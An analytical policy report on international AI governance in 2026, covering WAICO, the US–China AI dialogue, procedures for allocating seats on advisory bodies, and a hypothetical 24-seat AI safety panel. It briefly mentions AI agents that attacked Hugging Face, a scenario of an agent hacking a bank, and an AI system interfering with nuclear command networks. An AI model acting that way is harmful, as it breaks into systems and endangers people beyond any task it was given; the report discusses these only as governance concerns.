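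Governments that sign the agreement must then ratify or accept it. China said in November that it was the first country to ratify. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Клерк.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's acceptance decree. The date fits the decree better, since the decree was issued a week earlier. If the date applies only to the decree, we still don't know when the organization comes into legal existence.

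Delegates have nevertheless held a "first summit" in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and urged the others to address military uses of AI. An Iranian official said some members welcomed the idea of a department. Since delegates are still suggesting departments, they have probably not settled the organization's structure.

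WAICO was not yet fully operational in late November 2026. It had signatories, a host and a first meeting, but there was no clear public evidence of elected officers, working rules or substantive work. It had not necessarily stalled, since only four months had passed since the signing and its founders had announced no starting date. It had also postponed the hardest questions about composition. Every country that signs can become a member, but the members may still have to decide who leads the secretariat and who sits on any smaller governing body.

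### The US–China dialogue

Some AI talks involve only two governments. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch talks between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round in New York in September. The round was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report of a commerce ministry briefing. The governments therefore did not have to create a new channel, but trade negotiators were in charge of a subject that also concerns scientists and armed forces.

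The U.S. and Chinese leaders announced the dialogue at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. Both governments said the talks would cover risks and benefits, and they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "SI" and the Chinese one says "AI".

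With only two governments, there was no regional formula to negotiate, but questions remained about who would take part. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an incident and "who sits at each end" of the channel. As late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

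The two questions are connected because different incidents call for different people. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and he thinks they would need technical staff to do this. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She says word should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems. If only engineers monitored the channel, it might handle a break-in well but a nuclear command incident badly.

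Bessent set out modest aims for the next stage on 10 November. He expected the governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This overlaps with the work of the institutes' network, which does not include China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in the words of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

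The new understanding is broader but poorly defined. Bessent said in the same interview that humans should take part in "any" military decision made by AI and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The second standard does not cover smaller operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that at the end of November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

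By then the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. The dialogue's known results up to that date were a promise to build an alert channel and an oral understanding about military decisions. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even so, the dialogue includes both of the governments whose companies build most of the leading AI systems, while the institutes' network and WAICO each include only one.

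### Small or universal?

Starting with a small group of willing governments can be faster, but the AI cases do not show that it always is. The intervals below are measured from the public proposal or political decision to the first event that clearly marked a start.

| Body | Proposal or decision | First event | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | December 2018 | Launch, June 2020 | 18 |
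| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | 6 |
| Network of institutes | May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 |
| WAICO | July 2025 | Signing, July 2026 | 12 |
| US–China dialogue | May 2026 | First round, September 2026 | 4 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | First meeting, March 2026 | 17 |

These events are not equivalent, because the Safety Report had published something after six months, while WAICO had only a signed agreement after 12. The table still suggests that the number of founders matters less than what they have to agree on. The Safety Report involved about twice as many governments as the Global Partnership and started in a third of the time. Its founders did not have to ration seats, and no government had to approve the text. The Partnership's founders waited for one government that disputed the body's purpose.

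It is harder to measure how much exclusion damages trust. In November 2026, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed "small circles" in AI, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The complaint may have been sincere, tactical, or both, since China was recruiting members for WAICO at the time and had a strong incentive to make it.

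The American case suggests that including a government does not guarantee its support, even in a small body. The United States had a place in the Safety Report from the beginning but withdrew its support in the same month that it voted against the UN panel. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

For governments that want to take part, the timing of the invitation seems to matter. China joined the Safety Report's panel at the outset and still backed the report in 2026, but it never joined the Global Partnership, whose founders had made support for OECD principles a condition of membership. Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially since commenting on a report commits a government to much less than joining an organization. They do suggest that founders who hope to bring in a rival later should be careful about which rules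 they settle before it joins.

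## Procedures that break a deadlock, and what each costs

The founders of small AI bodies could leave out a government that objected. Negotiators who need every government to take part have to change the terms of the dispute instead. They can change how many seats there are, when each claimant gets one, who chooses the members, the rule for making decisions, or how far the deal binds anyone later. The table groups the main devices by which of these they change.

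| What changes | Device | Dispute it suits | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of seats | Enlargement | Every claimant wants to join and none will give way | Slower meetings, and almost impossible to undo | Applicants keep coming while members stop attending |
| | Observers and alternates | States that mainly want to be present | Lower status | Observers wait for years and press for full seats |
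| Timing | Rotation | Equal claims on a body that everyone expects to last | Lost experience and long waits | A member won't leave when its turn ends |
| | Shared terms | Two states in one region want the same seat | Very short service | The partners ask for a seat each |
| | Lots | Equal claims that nobody wants to judge | Ignores merit | The loser disputes the draw |
| | Interim members | Governments haven't agreed how to choose permanent ones | An unbalanced first group shapes the body's methods | The end date passes without new rules |
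| Chooser | Slate | Many candidates and little time | Power for whoever writes the list | States ask to vote on single names |
| | Default appointment | A state or group fails to nominate | The appointee lacks its backing | The state ignores the appointee |
| Decision rule | Silence procedure | A text on which almost everyone agrees | One objection stops it | Draft after draft meets an objection |
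| | Vote | A few objectors whose help the body can do without | The losers may stay away | The losers send no experts, data or money |
| | Consensus as a safeguard | A bloc fears that others will outvote it | Any member can block | Reports become empty or fail |
| Commitment | No-precedent clause or review date | States fear a lasting formula | The argument returns | Each review reopens everything |
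| | Deferral | A detail the body can start without | The dispute moves into the rules | The body can't adopt an agenda |

### Adding seats, or something short of a seat

Enlarging the body works when a shortage of seats is the only obstacle. The compensating seats on the Peacebuilding Commission were one form of enlargement. But states rarely give a seat back, so each enlargement is close to permanent.

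The outer space committee has gone furthest in adding members. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that six more states joined in 2026, bringing it to 110 members, and that another four had applied by the end of its June session. Only 84 countries attended that session, so at least 26 members were absent. The members could not agree on a report, which left them without an agenda or timetable for 2027.

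Martinez, whose foundation is an observer on the committee, argues that its size slows decisions and weakens what members finally accept. He also blames tension between the major space powers and a UN cash shortage, which cut the session by a day and delayed some documents until the last afternoon. One dispute was over an American objection to the term "developing countries". A single government could also have blocked a text over that term in a committee of 28, so growth probably made consensus harder but may not be why the committee ended without a report.

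Founders can first offer claimants observer status. By February 2007, six states, including Pakistan, Spain and Ukraine, had asked to join the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which then had 21 members. They attended three of its annual sessions as observers, and in November 2011 governments approved a draft resolution admitting all six, according to the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2011). The enlargement had to fit within the existing budget, and the Secretary-General was to report three years later on how it had affected the committee's work.

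This gave the committee time to see whether the newcomers would contribute, but those countries waited more than four and a half years for their seats. According to the United Nations, the committee's chair told the Assembly in 2018 that all 27 members and four observer countries had taken part in that year's session. The observers were probably waiting for seats too.

Governments can also argue about who may observe. At the first session of the biodiversity panel, IPBES, in January 2013, they could not agree on whether one member's objection should keep an organization out. As a trial for the next session only, they agreed that any member could object to a new observer and the others could vote to override the objection. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reports in its *Summary report, 21–26 January 2013* (2013) that they had not settled how large that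 vote should be. The draft required a third of the members, while China preferred two thirds.

### Taking turns

Rotation gives claimants the same seat in turn, and term sharing splits a single term between them. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Provisional summary record of the 11th meeting* (2006) explains how sharing would work for the Council's seats on the Peacebuilding Commission. The first state resigns in writing partway through the two-year term. The chair of its regional group then proposes another state from the group, and the Council elects that state to finish the term. The explanation included no way to make the first state resign, so the second had to rely on the first state's promise to do so.

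Sharing seats tends to postpone enlargement more than replace it. On the outer space committee, Cuba shared a seat with Peru, and Malaysia with South Korea. In June 2000 three of the four asked for full membership, according to the UN General Assembly's *Draft report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000). One objection was that members had agreed in 1994 not to enlarge the committee again until they had studied how enlargement affected its work. All four countries got full seats the following year anyway, along with Saudi Arabia and Slovakia. According to the United Nations, the resolution admitting them also stated that the committee would need no further enlargement for seven years, barring special circumstances.

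IPBES members settled a contest for their first chair by agreeing that regions would take turns. The candidates were Zakri Abdul Hamid of Malaysia and Robert Watson of the United Kingdom. The diplomat presiding over the session suggested that they each serve half of the term. The Western group and the Eastern European group agreed, but the African and Latin American groups did not. After late-night talks, the groups gave Zakri a full three-year term, made Watson a vice-chair and promised the next chair to the Western group. The full term gave Zakri time to get something done, but the promise reserved the next chair for one region three years in advance.

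They were more willing to split the lesser posts. South Korea and Nepal agreed that one would be a member of the bureau and the other its alternate, and that they would swap halfway through the term. Through several such arrangements, 18 states shared ten seats.

### Interim members

Governments can appoint interim members for a short, fixed period so that the body can start work while negotiations continue over how to choose its permanent members.

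In 2013 IPBES needed 25 scientists for its expert panel, but governments disagreed over how specific the selection guidelines should be about gender, disciplines and scientists from developing countries. They elected a panel for two years and postponed the guidelines to their next session. Each regional group chose its own five members, and the full meeting accepted all 25. The Asia-Pacific group planned to replace three of its five after one year, so that more scientists could share its places.

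IISD reports that the panel was at work in Bergen by early June, a little over four months after its election, and that governments agreed on rules for nominating future members later that year, at their second session in Antalya. The interim period therefore let the scientists start work before those rules were agreed, as its designers wanted.

The quality of the first panel suffered. Sharma, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, reported "tough negotiations" over its members and a smaller pool of candidates than delegates had expected. Norway complained on the day of the election that the panel had too few women and social scientists. A year later, the panel itself found that it did not have enough social scientists, economists and marine specialists, according to IISD's *IPBES interim MEP report calls for improved member selection* (2014).

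Interim members can also have lasting influence. In Bergen, the panel worked on the procedures for preparing assessment reports, which its successors would have to use. As sensible precautions, governments asked the panel to describe the expertise a future panel would need, and they put the unsuccessful nominees on a list of experts for later work.

### Ten claimants for six seats

Suppose, for illustration, that ten states with equally good claims want the six seats on a new body, and that members serve two-year terms.

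Enlargement gives all ten a seat at once, but it raises the number of members who can block a consensus from six to ten and the number of pairs who might have to settle a disagreement from 15 to 45.

Rotation puts the states in a fixed order. The first six take seats, and the other four replace them in turn. If four members leave every two years, no state waits more than two years for its first seat, but only two experienced members remain after each change. If two members leave every two years, four experienced members remain, but the last two states in the order wait four years. Either way, each state sits for six years in every ten.

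With shared terms, two states serve the full two years and the other eight pair up, with each pair splitting a seat into two one-year turns. Four states therefore wait a year for their turn. To be fair to the eight, the two full terms would have to go to different states each time. After ten years, every state would have had one full term and four half terms, which again adds up to six years.

| | Enlargement | Rotation, four leave | Rotation, two leave | Shared terms |
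|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members at any one time | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First change of members | None needed | After 2 years | After 2 years | After 1 year |
| Members who stay at that change | All 10 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Longest wait for a first seat | None | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Average wait across the ten states | None | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.4 years |

The best choice depends on how long the body will last. If its mandate runs for three years, the slower rotation never reaches the last two states, so they have no reason to accept it. The faster rotation gives the four states that join last one year each. Shared terms would seat all ten states within two years, but if the body met twice a year, a state with a one-year turn would attend two meetings and leave just as its diplomats had learned the subject. The slower rotation makes most sense for a permanent body whose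 members trust each other to keep to the order. Enlargement is simpler than any of these if ten people can still draft a report together.

### Letting someone else choose

A slate, like the Secretary-General's list for the AI panel, removes bargaining from the meeting. It works well when there are many candidates and both sides trust the person choosing them.

A default appointment goes further by having an outside authority fill a seat automatically if whoever has the right to fill it misses a deadline. The best-known examples come from arbitration, where one side could otherwise block a case by refusing to name an arbitrator. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each side names one of five arbitrators, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea fills any places the parties leave empty.

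The Philippines brought such a case against China over the South China Sea in January 2013. China refused to take part, so the president appointed an arbitrator to fill China's seat and three others, completing the five-member tribunal by that summer. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines. China rejected the ruling, and its officials attacked the appointments because the president who made them was Japanese. The default appointment did not secure China's participation. An advisory body would be in an even weaker position, because it could not issue a binding ruling without the absent state.

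Defaults are more promising where a regional group wants its seats but can't choose among its own candidates. The founders could set a date after which the chair would draw lots among them. The default should not appeal too much to any candidate, because one who expects to do well from it has no reason to settle. Lots are imperfect in this respect, since a candidate who would lose a vote would prefer an equal chance in a draw.

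A milder default keeps existing arrangements in place during the dispute. IPBES automatically readmitted observers from its first session to its second session, so the dispute affected only newcomers. This protected the work but favored the groups already admitted.

### Silence procedures

Under a silence procedure, a chair sends out a text with a deadline, and the text takes effect unless someone objects in time. The General Assembly adopted one in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out how it worked:

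1. The Assembly's President consulted its steering committee and sent the draft to every member state, with at least 72 hours to respond.
2. A state that objected had to write to the President before the deadline.
3. If nobody did, the President confirmed the adoption by letter. States could then explain their positions in writing, and the Assembly would take note of the decision when it could meet again.
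4. If someone objected, the President announced that the silence had been broken and could send the draft back for more talks. A revised draft then went through the same steps.

The silence procedure favors agreement when governments have mild doubts. A hesitant delegate can ask for more time in a meeting, but under this procedure has to object in writing, and a small mission may not get instructions from its capital within three days. The Assembly used the procedure until August and took note of the results on 3 September, according to the UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions adopted* (2020). The results included routine business such as audited accounts.

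The procedure gives a determined objector more power than a normal Assembly meeting, where the objector can force a vote but can be outvoted. In spring 2020 the Assembly had no technical means of voting remotely on resolutions, so one letter of objection was enough to stop a draft.

The Assembly's President tried to close this gap. A note by UN officials that April had described how a state might request a vote during or after a silence procedure. On 15 June, the President circulated a draft that would have let the Assembly vote on matters other than elections without meeting. Four days later, he told members in a letter that an objection had broken the silence (UN General Assembly, 2020), and the draft was never adopted. The Assembly could not overrule the objection by a remote vote because the draft itself would have created the procedure for holding one. Founders who want a vote as a fallback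 therefore need to agree on it before they start relying on silence.

For an advisory body, the silence procedure is best suited to replacing one member between meetings or confirming a list that governments have already discussed. It won't settle an open contest between two candidates, because the supporters of either can object. Governments may also let a text pass even though they are unhappy with it. If many of them then submit written explanations distancing themselves from the text, the chair should expect trouble at the next meeting.

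### What a vote cannot settle

A vote decides whether an appointment is valid, but to do its job the body also needs states to nominate good scientists, share data, pay contributions and use its advice, and a majority can't order them to do so. The Soviet boycott after the 1958 vote harmed the outer space committee far more than American opposition harmed the AI panel's first report.

Before calling a vote, the majority should therefore work out what the body needs from the states likely to lose. The number of opponents is a poor guide to this. The body may keep the cooperation of forty governments that opposed the membership list and still lack data that only one absent government holds.

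The possibility of a vote can be useful even if nobody calls one. IPBES members agreed in 2013 that a two-thirds majority would be enough if consensus failed, partly to prevent the "hijacking of an issue by one member". They still negotiated late into the night to avoid voting on their chair. Both candidates ended up with a post, which a ballot for a single chair could not have ensured.

Using consensus as a safeguard helped keep the Soviet Union in the outer space committee, but members may find the rule hard to drop later if that also requires consensus.

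### Why deferral often moves the dispute to the rules

When governments put off a dispute over seats, the body's rules of procedure often determine who wins it. A government that expects to lose a vote then has good reason to resist any rule that allows voting. If the body has to adopt its first rules by consensus, that government can hold them up alone.

The founders of the chemicals panel agreed in 2025 that members would decide matters of substance by consensus and could vote on procedure, but left most other rules as drafts. At the panel's first session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), members borrowed one election rule from the UN Environment Assembly to choose a chair. They later used it to fill seven more places on the ten-member bureau, all in regions that had put forward no more candidates than they had seats.

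The Eastern European group had more candidates than seats, and Russia opposed any vote that its nominee might lose. Adopting all of the Environment Assembly's rules would have allowed such a vote, so the dispute over rules was partly a dispute over those seats. Colombia proposed using those rules for that session only, and many members agreed, but Russia, the Asia-Pacific group, Brazil, Argentina and several others opposed it. By the end of the week, members had agreed on 12 of the 50 rules but had not adopted an agenda, set up a trust fund or fixed a date for the next meeting.

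The empty seats can't explain all of this, since the Asia-Pacific group already had its places on the bureau and still opposed Colombia's motion. Members also disagreed about how often to meet, whether some sessions could be private, and how much say states should have over observers. Filling the uncontested seats first did at least give the panel a bureau that could arrange another session.

IPBES also deferred difficult questions in 2013, including the admission of observers and the guidelines for selecting experts, but it kept working. Governments had adopted some of its rules in Panama the year before, so they could elect officers and approve a budget while the disputed passages stayed in brackets. Deferral is much safer once a body has enough rules to run a meeting. If it has none, the founding text should say that the parent organ's rules apply until members adopt their own.

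### Which device to try first

Negotiators should generally begin with devices they can reverse and leave until last those that may drive a participant away.

1. Add a review date or a no-precedent clause. Either may be enough for a state that mainly fears a lasting formula.
2. Offer observer places or alternates. These can be limited to one session, and they reveal who actually turns up.
3. Appoint interim members, with an end date and a plan for agreeing the permanent rules before then.
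4. Arrange rotation or shared terms, and put the order in writing. Changing it later means breaking a promise to the states still waiting.
5. Ask a trusted person to prepare a slate. Circulating it informally first can bring out serious objections before anyone has to take a public position.
6. Add seats, preferably with a limit on further growth. This comes late because the new members will probably stay for good.
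7. Offer consensus as a safeguard if the body can't do without a state that fears being outvoted. Every later decision will be harder.
8. Hold a vote or use a default appointment if the body can work without the losing side.

Negotiators use a default last, but it has to be in the founding text because governments are more likely to accept one before they know whose candidate it will hurt. Deferral has no fixed place in the order because its risk depends on whether the body already has working rules.

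Going through every step would also help a government that only wants delay, since each new offer gives it another few months. Negotiators can limit this by announcing at the start when they will move to a vote, and by skipping procedures that don't address the objection, such as adding seats when a state objects to one candidate or rotating seats when a state fears being outvoted.

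## Setting up an advisory body on AI safety

Governments that want advice on AI safety already have the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, both of which rely mainly on published research. A further body would justify another dispute over seats only if it could give governments information that those two can't. Its best chance of doing so is to review evidence that companies and governments keep to themselves, such as test results and incident records. The 24-seat body described below is a hypothetical example of how founders might design one for that purpose, and no government has proposed it.

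### Where the older cases are a weaker guide

Much of the experience with earlier advisory bodies also applies to AI. Regional groups will still want guaranteed seats, rival powers will fear a hostile majority, and governments that dislike the body will find it easy to delay. But AI differs from the earlier subjects in four ways that affect the body's design.

AI companies hold much of the expertise and most of the unpublished evidence. The governments that argued over the outer space committee ran their own space programs, so they had something to share once they joined. The US government might have little to share about AI. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the voluntary White House accord on superintelligence does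 not either. The main federal agency for testing AI has $15 million a year and its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it splits oversight among several agencies and has no specialized institute in charge.

The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, are rivals, as the two space powers were in 1958, so a voting rule that protects a state from hostile majorities may help again. But the space committee never asked either power to open its rockets to inspection, and a body that reads unpublished test results would ask for something closer to that. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up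 a trained model), while the United States has no incentive to let international agreements constrain an industry it could regulate at home. Both objections concern enforceable agreements, so an advisory body might have more success. But even voluntary cooperation has proved fragile. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the network of national AI institutes has weakened as the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing.

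The rivals still agree on some texts. In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The statement lists topics related to growth, such as investment and workforce training, but not safety. Scientists have gone further and addressed safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets priorities for AI safety research, lists participants from a Chinese government institute, South Korea's safety institute and several Western organizations.

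Founders will probably have to leave military uses out of the body's remit. The outer space committee left them out and still produced treaties, but civilian and military AI are harder to separate because the same model can serve both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from a commercial company. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, left out military AI that November. The omission matters less for the most urgent cases, which no panel of scientists could handle anyway. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes one such case, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and either government has minutes to decide whether the other has attacked.

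Findings about AI also go out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February and covered evidence up to December 2025. Updates had already come out between the yearly editions, including one on technical safeguards by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. By September 2026 the UN panel was reporting that the main challenge had begun to move from AI models to AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. A six-month stall would take up half of a yearly AI cycle, compared with about 8% of one of the climate panel's long assessment cycles.

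### The question, and whose help it needs

The body's question should be narrow enough to limit how many groups can claim a seat. In the illustration, the body assesses which severe harms the most capable AI systems could cause now or within a year, how strong the evidence is, and how effective known safeguards are. Because this question refers to harms rather than a type of technology, the founders would not have needed new terms of reference when attention moved from models to agents. It also does not cover which policies governments should adopt.

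By comparison, the UN panel covers seven areas, including the economy, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua. The ICC, speaking for business, wanted the UN text to say that the panel would only summarize existing knowledge and do no research of its own. The illustrative body would also run no tests, but it could read others' unpublished tests.

The body needs results from most of the leading developers, or from institutes that have tested their systems, to answer the question. It does not strictly need any government's vote. Founders who confuse government support with access to test results may spend a year winning over a foreign ministry that can't provide any.

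The founders of an advisory body on AI safety have to decide how many governments to invite. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for global participation is effectiveness, because people who misuse AI can move to countries outside the rules or hide where they are. Fairness is another argument. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a count in which seven states had joined all seven major AI governance initiatives and 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from developing countries, though it expects India, Brazil and South Africa to improve matters.

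Wide participation also brings in knowledge that a small group may lack. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN panel, told the Bridgetown summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, Berliner Zeitung reports. That is a good reason to test safeguards in those languages, though it does not prove that they fail there. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and argued that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank.

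Advocates of a small start care most about speed. Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, uses the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, as his model. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. He thinks governments could build a similar body for AI within months and that China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. An article in *Fortune* (2026), by a former designer of FATF standards, adds that the model needs no treaty ratification and puts duties on companies as well as governments.

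The Financial Action Task Force grew partly because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. An advisory body has no blacklist, so its founders can't count on other governments joining later. Giving it one would make each seat more valuable and therefore harder to share out.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) tries to satisfy both sides with two tracks. The track on advanced AI would admit states that meet criteria such as national AI capability or jurisdiction over leading developers, and the other would cover AI in the public interest. Capability criteria suit a safety body better than shared political principles, because China would meet them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes joining a club based on such principles as "a declaration of political kinship". Two tracks would still leave most developing countries discussing AI's benefits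 while others discussed its dangers, which is close to what they already complain about.

The illustration therefore separates the founders from the pool of experts. A few dozen governments could adopt the text, but scientists from every country could apply, and all five regions would have seats from the start. Any government could join the founders later by accepting the text and would then vote at the review, though this would only partly make up for missing the first negotiation.

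A group of roughly the right size to found an advisory body may already exist. At the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Fewer governments may be willing to found a body, because signing a declaration is much easier than paying for a secretariat.

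### States or experts

Experts serving in a personal capacity should weigh the evidence, but governments may ignore a report they had no part in. The most detailed attempt to solve this problem is an Oxford paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). It proposes a council of 40 states, an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people, and four working groups with 15 to 20 outside experts each, for a total of 75 to 100 experts.

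The General Assembly would elect the council for three-year terms, with three or four seats reserved for each region, leaving 20 to 25 seats open to any state. Leading AI countries would have seats by custom. The Secretary-General would propose a slate of experts for the council to approve. The experts would draft a yearly report, and any council member could add a dissenting footnote. The council would need a two-thirds vote to change the text, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus.

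The best feature of this design is that the working groups would release their reports as preliminary drafts before the council voted on the yearly report. Governments could still soften the yearly report, but anyone could compare it with the drafts. Working groups could also publish short reports on urgent topics without waiting for the yearly cycle.

The voting rules are less reassuring because, if all 40 states vote, 27 can rewrite a scientific finding and 14 can block the whole report. Morse and colleagues argue that governments will publicize and use a report they have approved, which is probably true. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, notes that requiring consensus has exposed the climate panel to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and predicts the same pressure on an AI body. A two-thirds rule would reduce that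 pressure but not remove it.

Electing the council would also have delayed the choice of experts. A custom cannot guarantee seats for the leading AI countries if the Assembly votes by secret ballot, and a firm guarantee would be open to the objection that Brazil and Argentina made to permanent seats on the Peacebuilding Commission.

The illustrative body borrows the use of early drafts and dissenting footnotes but has no council. Governments would have 21 days to comment on each yearly report, and the experts would publish the comments with their replies. Without control over the report, governments would have less reason to promote its findings, and some would cite that lack of control as a reason to ignore them.

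In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) instead proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. Such an assembly would be well suited to deciding how much risk people should accept. Its members would still need to be told what the risks are, so it could use an expert panel's reports but couldn't replace the panel.

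### Twenty-four seats

Proposed expert bodies vary widely in size. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests five to seven members to judge whether AI companies have given real answers about who can stop a dangerous project. It assigns seats by field, including safety research, law and institutional investment. A group this small could meet within weeks, but it can't give five regions a meaningful share of the seats, and governments would have little reason to think of it as theirs. A body of 24 would be close in size to the chemical weapons board and the biodiversity panel's expert group, which have 25 seats each, so there is some experience of bodies that size doing scientific work.

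In the illustration, each of the five regional groups has at least three members, which takes up 15 seats. The other nine go to people who fill gaps in expertise. No more than two members can have the same nationality, and a person with two nationalities counts toward both limits. The table compares the guaranteed seats with each group's share of UN membership and shows one possible result.

| Group | Proportional share of 24 | Guaranteed seats | Possible expertise seats | Possible total |
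|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 6.7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6.7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Eastern European | 2.9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4.1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Western European and other | 3.6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 9 | 24 |

Africa fares worst under the formula, with guaranteed seats amounting to less than half its proportional share. Raising the minimum to four would help, but it would leave only four seats for expertise and guarantee both European groups more than their proportional share. Lowering it to two would leave 14 seats for expertise, most of which would probably go to countries with large AI industries. Three is a compromise, and African governments could reasonably ask for one or two of the nine expertise seats.

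No group can hold a majority, because even one that won all nine expertise seats would have only 12 of the 24. Under the nationality limit, members must come from at least 12 countries, and Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats.

As with the UN panel, a selector already in office would draw up the list. The founding text could name, for example, the head of an international network of science academies. The selector would fill the 15 regional seats first, list the missing skills and then fill the nine expertise seats with people who have them. If the selector filled the expertise seats first, any skills still missing would have to be found in regions that still had vacancies.

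### Company scientists and unpublished evidence

Morse and colleagues would bar anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the Expert Committee but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. They would also create a separate advisory council for companies. Their ban would not cover former employees, and it doesn't clearly deal with those who still own shares in a former employer, even though the shares could be worth more to a member than any salary.

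*The Future of the AI Summit Series* proposes adding the leading AI companies to its track on advanced AI. That makes sense for a summit, where companies can make promises, but they would have a conflict of interest on a body that assesses their products.

The illustration allows three company employees among the 24, with no more than one from any company and none as chair. All candidates would publish their jobs, funding and shareholdings before the founders vote. *Who Can Say No?* judges independence by who can remove members and who pays them. By that test, no single government or donor should be able to remove or pay a member. The founders could pay three years' costs into a common fund at the start, which would also weaken any threat to withdraw money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on organizations that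 would check AI companies, likewise treats separating payers from evaluators as a basic condition of financial independence.

Getting access to unpublished evidence is the hardest part of the design. Companies might agree to it more readily if the body asked for test results and incident records but never for model weights. Because their countries are rivals, American and Chinese companies are unlikely to show sensitive results to members from the other country. At most four members can come from these two countries, so at least 20 can come from elsewhere. Five of those could form a reading group that examines each company's documents on its premises and tells the other members what the documents support and how strongly. The other members would have to trust the group, and the United States and China might not.

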